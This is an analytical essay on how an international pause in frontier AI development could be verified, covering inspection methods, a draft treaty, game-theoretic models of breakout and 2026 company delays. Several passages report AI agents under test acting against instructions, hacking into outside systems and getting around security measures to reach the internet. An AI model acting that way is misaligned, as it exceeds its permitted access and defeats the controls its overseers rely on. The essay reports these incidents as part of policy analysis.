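Inspectors could learn much more inside a data centre that its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose watching every entrance so that nobody can carry chips in or out unseen. They think this could be ready in under two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that inspectors could check a building's design for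 hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. Measuring power draw may also show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Inspectors could rerun declared work to see whether the owner described it honestly, and insist that the owner switch the chips off if they still had doubts.

These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at spreading a training run across many small sites. If thousands of home computers could carry out a training run, checks on AI chips would miss it.

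A pause also has to cover research, because better methods let developers train a more capable model on the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers have stopped. Small experiments are nearly impossible to detect. Developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them at a scale that is easier to detect.

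People are easier to track than small experiments. Only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier, and Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. A government could pay people who come forward, as the US financial regulator does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. This would stop people from using the results of secret research on monitored chips, though it would not stop the research itself.

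These checks depend on AI research needing people. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it may have almost no staff who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially if AI can do the research itself before governments reach an agreement.

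### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes most of these methods. The paper, by four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts an agreement that governments might sign, with the United States and China leading a coalition that other countries would join.

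The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10^23 operations. People could keep using existing models, but the ban would cover new models trained with fewer operations than some that companies had already released. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

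To enforce these limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and move them into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together anywhere else. At half speed, 16 such chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so cheating with a private cluster of legal size would be very slow.

The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods from an approved list. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

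The United States and China would form the initial executive council, and each could veto its decisions, including new policies. The head of the technical staff could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The veto gives both governments a reason to join, but it also lets either block a tighter limit after a research breakthrough.

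Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a country were caught working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions to stop weapons programmes. It is easier to imagine such an intervention against a small country than against the United States or China, which might refuse to back down.

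They list serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers and computing. They also acknowledge that a country that abandoned the agreement could move quickly using existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories would give everyone else a decade or more to react, but would also take away the AI services people already use. Above all, they say, governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

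Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also warned that a pause should start before AI can do much of the work of AI development, because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Because agents already do so much AI research, an agreement reached now might need those more intrusive controls.

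### Inspections as a threat to security

Governments may refuse inspections even when they intend to keep an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating likely to fail, but if they see too much, the inspected country becomes easier to attack or outcompete. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible even though both countries would be better off with one.

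After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore never saw enough to be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

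By this reasoning, a limit on very large data centres is the most promising part of an AI agreement, since satellites can detect them. Limits on research are the least promising, because checking them means reading code and questioning staff. Inspectors reading code could also expose secrets, since the same data centre might run military or intelligence software. A program could reduce this risk by reviewing the code and reporting only whether it breaks the rules, but both governments would have to trust that program.

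AI companies already face the problem of letting outsiders check their work without helping competitors. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will give several outside organisations a permanent place inside it to track how much of its AI research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Treaty inspectors, some of them from a rival country, would want the same information.

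A government's insistence on secrecy can also change. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

Detecting a breakout is useful only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out how long that time might be and how it changes during a pause. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap closes.

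Suppose the leader halts when a follower is six months behind and the gap is 100 points. Each month, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap. The follower starts out gaining 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that pace. But as the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn from the leader. After six months, 31 points remain and diffusion adds only about 4 points a month. The follower catches up after 12 months, twice its original lag.

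If the side that is behind starts with a gap of *G* points, gains *a* points a month from its own research, and closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month through diffusion, it catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months. With little diffusion, this is close to the original lag.

Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, rather than deriving them from the model, and calculated how strong diffusion must be for both to hold. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up only about six months after an American pause begins. That would be right if the company relied on its own research, but if most of its progress came from copying, it would take considerably longer to catch up with a leader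 that had paused.

The time a follower needs to catch up with the leader gets shorter during a pause, because companies keep installing chips to serve their customers and a country that secretly restarts research can use them. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year. A follower that breaks out at the start of the pause takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of pausing it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' AI models hasn't changed. The *response window* is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

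### When monitoring is worth its cost

A shorter window makes cheating more tempting, so inspectors have to look harder. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the pause and isn't caught in time gets 3.2. If it is caught in time, its rival starts racing too, and each gets 1.0.

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, per month, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes undiscovered until it is too late is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

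e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032.

An agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so m can be at most 0.056. With these numbers, the window has to be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months of pausing.

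| Change to the example | Cooperation can hold until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy, but is still six months behind | Never |

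Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more worth keeping. Halving the cost of monitoring buys twice as much monitoring for the same money. The 31.8 months in that case is close to the planned end of a 36-month pause. A follower that broke the pause that late would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that no evidence guides some of the national values, so these dates are not forecasts. The example does show that an agreement can fail even though nobody has cheated and the leader's advantage looks the same as on the first day. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in chips or a larger gain from cooperation.

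Deterring a breakout is also much easier than preventing one. At the start of the example, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would catch 32% of breakouts in time, so a government that misjudged its interests and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, m would have to be about 0.19, which would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

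The result also changes when the payoffs reflect the dangers in Gan's own scenario, where a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. Restarting is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival cheat, and the rival knows it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that convinces its rival that racing is suicidal makes a pause more attractive, but it also makes its own threat to race less believable.

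Two assumptions may lead the model to underestimate how long a pause would hold. First, in the model a follower can secretly run its entire research programme, whereas under an agreement like the draft it could use only chips that inspectors had missed, unless it broke out openly. Second, the model assumes that compute keeps growing, but this growth could be limited, and some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in its main scenario the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first once it restarted.

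### When delay lowers the risk

Verifying a pause is worthwhile only if the pause makes a catastrophe less likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from the existence of a model with a given capability, and accumulates every month the model exists. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard unless people use the time to make the models safer.

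A month of delay therefore lowers the risk if the safety knowledge gained in that month removes more future danger than the current model creates in the same time. This is true when m × A is greater than w, where m is now the monthly gain in safety knowledge, A is the future danger and w is the danger the current model creates each month.

Gan applies this to a single developer in the same 18-month scenario used for the three competing companies. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, and a one-month pause at that point would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By month 15.9, a pause would raise the chance instead, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause adds danger at any point.

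Delaying a pause can be better if later models are more useful for safety research and earlier findings go out of date. When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what people learn at the start is lost by then, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Gan fitted these numbers to the AI Futures Project's guesses, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

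A limit on risk can increase the danger when the leading developer has a rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly limit cuts the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, ignoring other developers. With a follower racing behind, the same limit raises the chance of a catastrophe worldwide from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up having done less safety research.

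A 12-month pause at the start does much better, cutting the worldwide risk from 80% to 27% if both countries pause and to 29% if only the leader does. Pausing alone works almost as well for that long, which counts against the claim that it achieves nothing. But the follower catches up just as the pause ends, so the leader couldn't safely pause longer without an agreement.

Both figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to defend against the other's. If the other country's AI remains dangerous, the risk is 79% instead of 7%, even with a two-year joint pause. So the benefit of a pause depends heavily on whether both countries become safer and on what happens when the pause ends.

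### Growth in chips, better methods and the American lead

Compute may be growing more slowly than in Gan's example. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the follower's compute grew at that rate and it still initially needed 12 months to catch up, a rough version of Gan's calculation suggests that cooperation could hold until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. But a worldwide average may be misleading because American export controls limit what China can buy.

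Estimates of the American lead are fairly close. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months, citing a comparison of models' scores by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months. But a pause agreement depends more on how much of China's progress comes from copying than on the size of the lead. If none of it did, a country six months behind would catch up in six months, less than the 6.9 months the example requires, and no agreement could start. Gan's 81% is calculated from assumed numbers, and the real share could be much lower.

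A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two most recent years it covers as in the two years before. A six-month lag at the faster pace is therefore nearly twice as large a gap in ability as at the old pace, and a follower working at the old pace would need almost a year to close it.

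Better methods are a more serious problem for any limit on compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that they had contributed more to the growth in capabilities in recent years than extra computing power had. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute went into Claude models, so inspectors couldn't safely infer a model's training compute from its capabilities.

Scher and colleagues use a rate at which the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. If that continues, the draft's threshold for a ban would have to drop from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21 within five years to keep out the same models. That is below even the draft's threshold for monitoring, and the 16 chips that anyone may own could perform that many operations in about six days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations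 needed by a factor of about seven.

A limit on compute alone would therefore weaken every year, and governments would also have to restrict research, which inspectors find hardest to check. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because people need it to test new methods. Taking chips away from a project would slow its research as well as its training runs.

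Another option is to limit what a model can do, however its developer built it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better training methods lower the loss, as more chips do, so a developer couldn't get around the limit by training more efficiently.

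The measure misses the second stage, in which developers train a model to solve problems, write code and behave as they want. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do after this stage. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but thinks a full system for pacing would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. To check the figures, an inspector would also need access to the model, which a rival government would be reluctant to grant.

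## What AI companies and governments have done when asked to slow down

No governments have agreed to a pause, so inspectors have not yet had one to check. But since 2023 campaigners, employees and executives have repeatedly asked AI developers to slow down, and developers and governments have had to respond. In 2026 some of them interrupted their work.

People use the word "pause" for different things. A *delay* postpones one step, such as a training run or a product launch, while other research continues. A *slowdown* makes capabilities grow more slowly for months or years, which is what advocates of pacing want. A *halt* stops all work on more capable models, as the signatories of the 2023 open letter asked. A company can delay a training run and hardly slow down if its researchers use the wait to find better methods.

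### Promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, six months after the open letter. The company sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, and promised to stop training more capable models if it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it would not develop a model further if the risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised governments not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that the companies themselves would set.

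Companies copied each other's promises, which required little of them while no model came near the limits, but they also included exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Under a broader exception in the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to an existing risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause that applied if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any loosening of its safeguards and to check that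 it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every developer has such a clause, a single careless one frees all the others. If five developers are each 90% likely to keep to their safeguards, independently of one another, the chance that nobody triggers the clause is only 59%.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. The third version of its safety policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders considered it ahead in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors continued. Anthropic's new rule can require a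 delay only when the company is in the lead, and only until a rival catches up.

### Training pauses and the employee letter

Four months later, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes. Marina Favaro, Anthropic's head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, made the call because they feared that AI would soon be capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. No joint pause followed. A centre at Fudan University pointed out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation of nearly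 $1 trillion, only days before the call.

AI companies first paused training after AI agents being tested acted against instructions and got into outside computer systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and a long pause could have sent customers to a competitor with a better model.

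On 28 July, after the incidents but before most of the announcements, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build an international mechanism that could slow the automation of AI research if necessary. Amodei, Kaplan and Clark signed, as did Pachocki of OpenAI. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

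The signatories were asking for a slowdown that their employers could not easily carry out alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, drew a parallel with the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

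Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses, which seems doubtful in OpenAI's case. Two days after the letter appeared, Axios was already reporting Altman's statement that the security breach had forced the company to pause training. Both companies also paused because of their own incidents, not to match a rival's restraint.

OpenAI's second reason was preliminary evidence, disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. This made Astra a rare test of a company's written rule about slowing down. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra's reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks and put later training plans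 on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal."

OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed. That extra compute can't be used to train or run models. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after the post. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. The rule led to a short delay and better monitoring.

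Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he objected that they were ad hoc, and wanted all the leading developers to pace their work in a way that outsiders could predict and verify.

### Amodei's September essay

Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting in early September. Amodei published a fuller plan on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for changing pace. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the summer's incidents had convinced Amodei that a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such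 agents might exist within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps, which he thought could overlap:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives an outside group such as METR lasting access, much like an employee's, so that it can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support, because of the competition law that also worries other companies.
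3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would slow anything down. The first is useful for verifying a slowdown, but Anthropic's immediate commitment did not require the company to train less.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares using them to study how to control AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

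This is a good argument about laboratory research, and it fits the theoretical result that a later pause can be worth more if later models are more useful to study. It is weaker for the other things the 2023 signatories wanted. Setting up a regulator, arranging independent audits and deciding who pays when AI causes harm did not require a misbehaving agent to study. Amodei himself was still asking for some of these measures in November 2026. A six-month pause in 2023 might have brought them forward, but only if governments had used the time. Companies were free to carry on afterwards, which suggests that few governments would have hurried.

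Two competitors, Altman and Elon Musk, backed the proposal within two days, and a third, Demis Hassabis, did so more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. The White House pushed back. In October Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

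### The November essay and the six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The first applies to a pause that authoritarian states do not join, and the other two are reasons not to want a pause. He offers little support for the claim that a joint pause is infeasible, and his own company had called for one in June. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so he thinks a company can stop.

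In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time to improve the model's *alignment*, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if nothing else changed, Anthropic was giving up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

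Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

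As the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that even this short gap prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend the wait.

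*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of the run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and running experiments until January, and the new model will benefit from whatever they find.

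| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The second row also rests on the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

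A 14-day wait gains more time than a six-week delay because it recurs with each new model and holds back more progress as AI does more of the research. If a new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor did, keeping it out of research for 14 days loses about 2.3 days of progress at the faster pace, since people and the older model keep working. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait loses seven days, and a 75-day wait loses more than five weeks. A rule like this has little effect while AI is a modest help and the most effect when self-improvement is running fast, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow it.

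The delay could have benefits that the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before starting the run, and six weeks of preparation could make the model safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. Moving 100 people could matter more than the arrival date. But in the ordinary sense of the words, Anthropic did not pause AI development, and its slowdown was slight.

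| Measure in 2026 | What stopped | What carried on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on Astra models | Other research and sales | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Sales of existing models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Other research and sales | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | The same research with older models | 14 days per model |

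All four are delays. The waiting period comes closest to a slowdown, because it would repeat.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that the November delay slowed the company down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they are allowed to publish what they see.

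### OpenAI's ceiling and Google's speed

Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman had told the UN Security Council in early November that developers should delay training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026).

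Reece says that Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it gets. Taken literally, OpenAI's idea of a ceiling is stricter than a speed limit, because it would stop capabilities from growing until confidence in safety improved, while a speed limit would only slow them. Its effect would depend on where the ceiling was and who decided that safety had improved enough to raise it. A company that set its own ceiling could always find reasons to be confident in safety.

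Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, complains that Altman runs one of the few companies able to do something about the pace of AI progress. OpenAI had in fact already paused in the summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet. The September delay may be a second one or a later account of the summer pause.

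Google seems to have been speeding up. According to *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, credited recent gains in its Gemini models, and their faster release, partly to progress in recursive self-improvement. He welcomed the process that Amodei wanted to restrain a day later. Anthropic had also sped up. ABC News reports that METR found the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a six-week delay, that speed leaves the company well ahead of where it would have been at its 2025 pace.

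Developers have copied each other's safety practices more readily than each other's delays. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, Amodei noted that OpenAI had begun in the summer to assess the risks of its internal training and use of models, before Anthropic proposed requiring this by law. In December, Anthropic also published figures using the measure of capability that OpenAI's Pachocki had suggested. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He says that when someone turns down another company because of a safety practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell that company why, and it usually becomes interested in the practice. This pressure probably works for audits and risk reports, which help a company recruit without putting it behind its competitors. It may do much less to bring about a long delay, which would put the company behind.

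### Charges of self-interest

Sceptics think the leading companies want to slow the race because they are winning it, or because they need an excuse. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that Amodei's moral concerns and his interests can't coincide. He observes that Amodei was very concerned in September, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. The sale raised $81 billion on 19 November, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

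Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish it. METR cannot punish Anthropic, which decides how much access METR gets and can withdraw it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. One day's price can't show what caused the rise, and shares in a newly listed company move a lot. Still, the rise makes it hard to claim that capital markets would punish any company that held back for six weeks.

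The other charge is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would cost a small company far more, relative to its size, than a giant. One reader quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open models or China.

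Two of Amodei's proposals don't fit this charge well. He wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on both points, though he is critical of the company. The proposed waiting period would also burden developers with the strongest models most, because only they have a new frontier model to leave idle. An advocate's motives matter when deciding who should write the rules, but they don't change how much a waiting period would slow self-improvement.

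Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, because he thinks its racing makes everyone else race harder. The usual defence is that dropping out would make a good outcome less likely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts this in numbers, saying things might go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% of the time if somebody else does.

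That calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic is first and 60% if it drops out, and that it has a one-in-three chance of being first if it stays in. Staying in is better only if the chance of a good outcome when a rival wins remains above 50%, because 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%. If the extra competition lowers the rivals' figure from 60% to 45%, leaving would be safer. No one knows the real numbers, and they also depend on whether Anthropic's example makes rivals more careful, as Amodei believes it does.

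### The US government

The strongest act of restraint in 2026 came from the US government, which opposes a slowdown. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to the market on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked developers only to let the government examine top models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing system.

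The order delayed sales for 19 days, and Anthropic could keep training. But it shows that the US government already has a legal tool that can immediately take a frontier model away from customers, and that a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars complied. The obstacle to slowing down American companies is unwillingness to use such tools for that purpose.

Republican leaders cite China to explain their unwillingness to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that a moratorium would lose the American edge to China, and Trump rejected a slowdown days after Amodei's September essay. Both were arguing against the United States stopping alone, whereas the employees who wrote in July had asked for an international effort with American backing.

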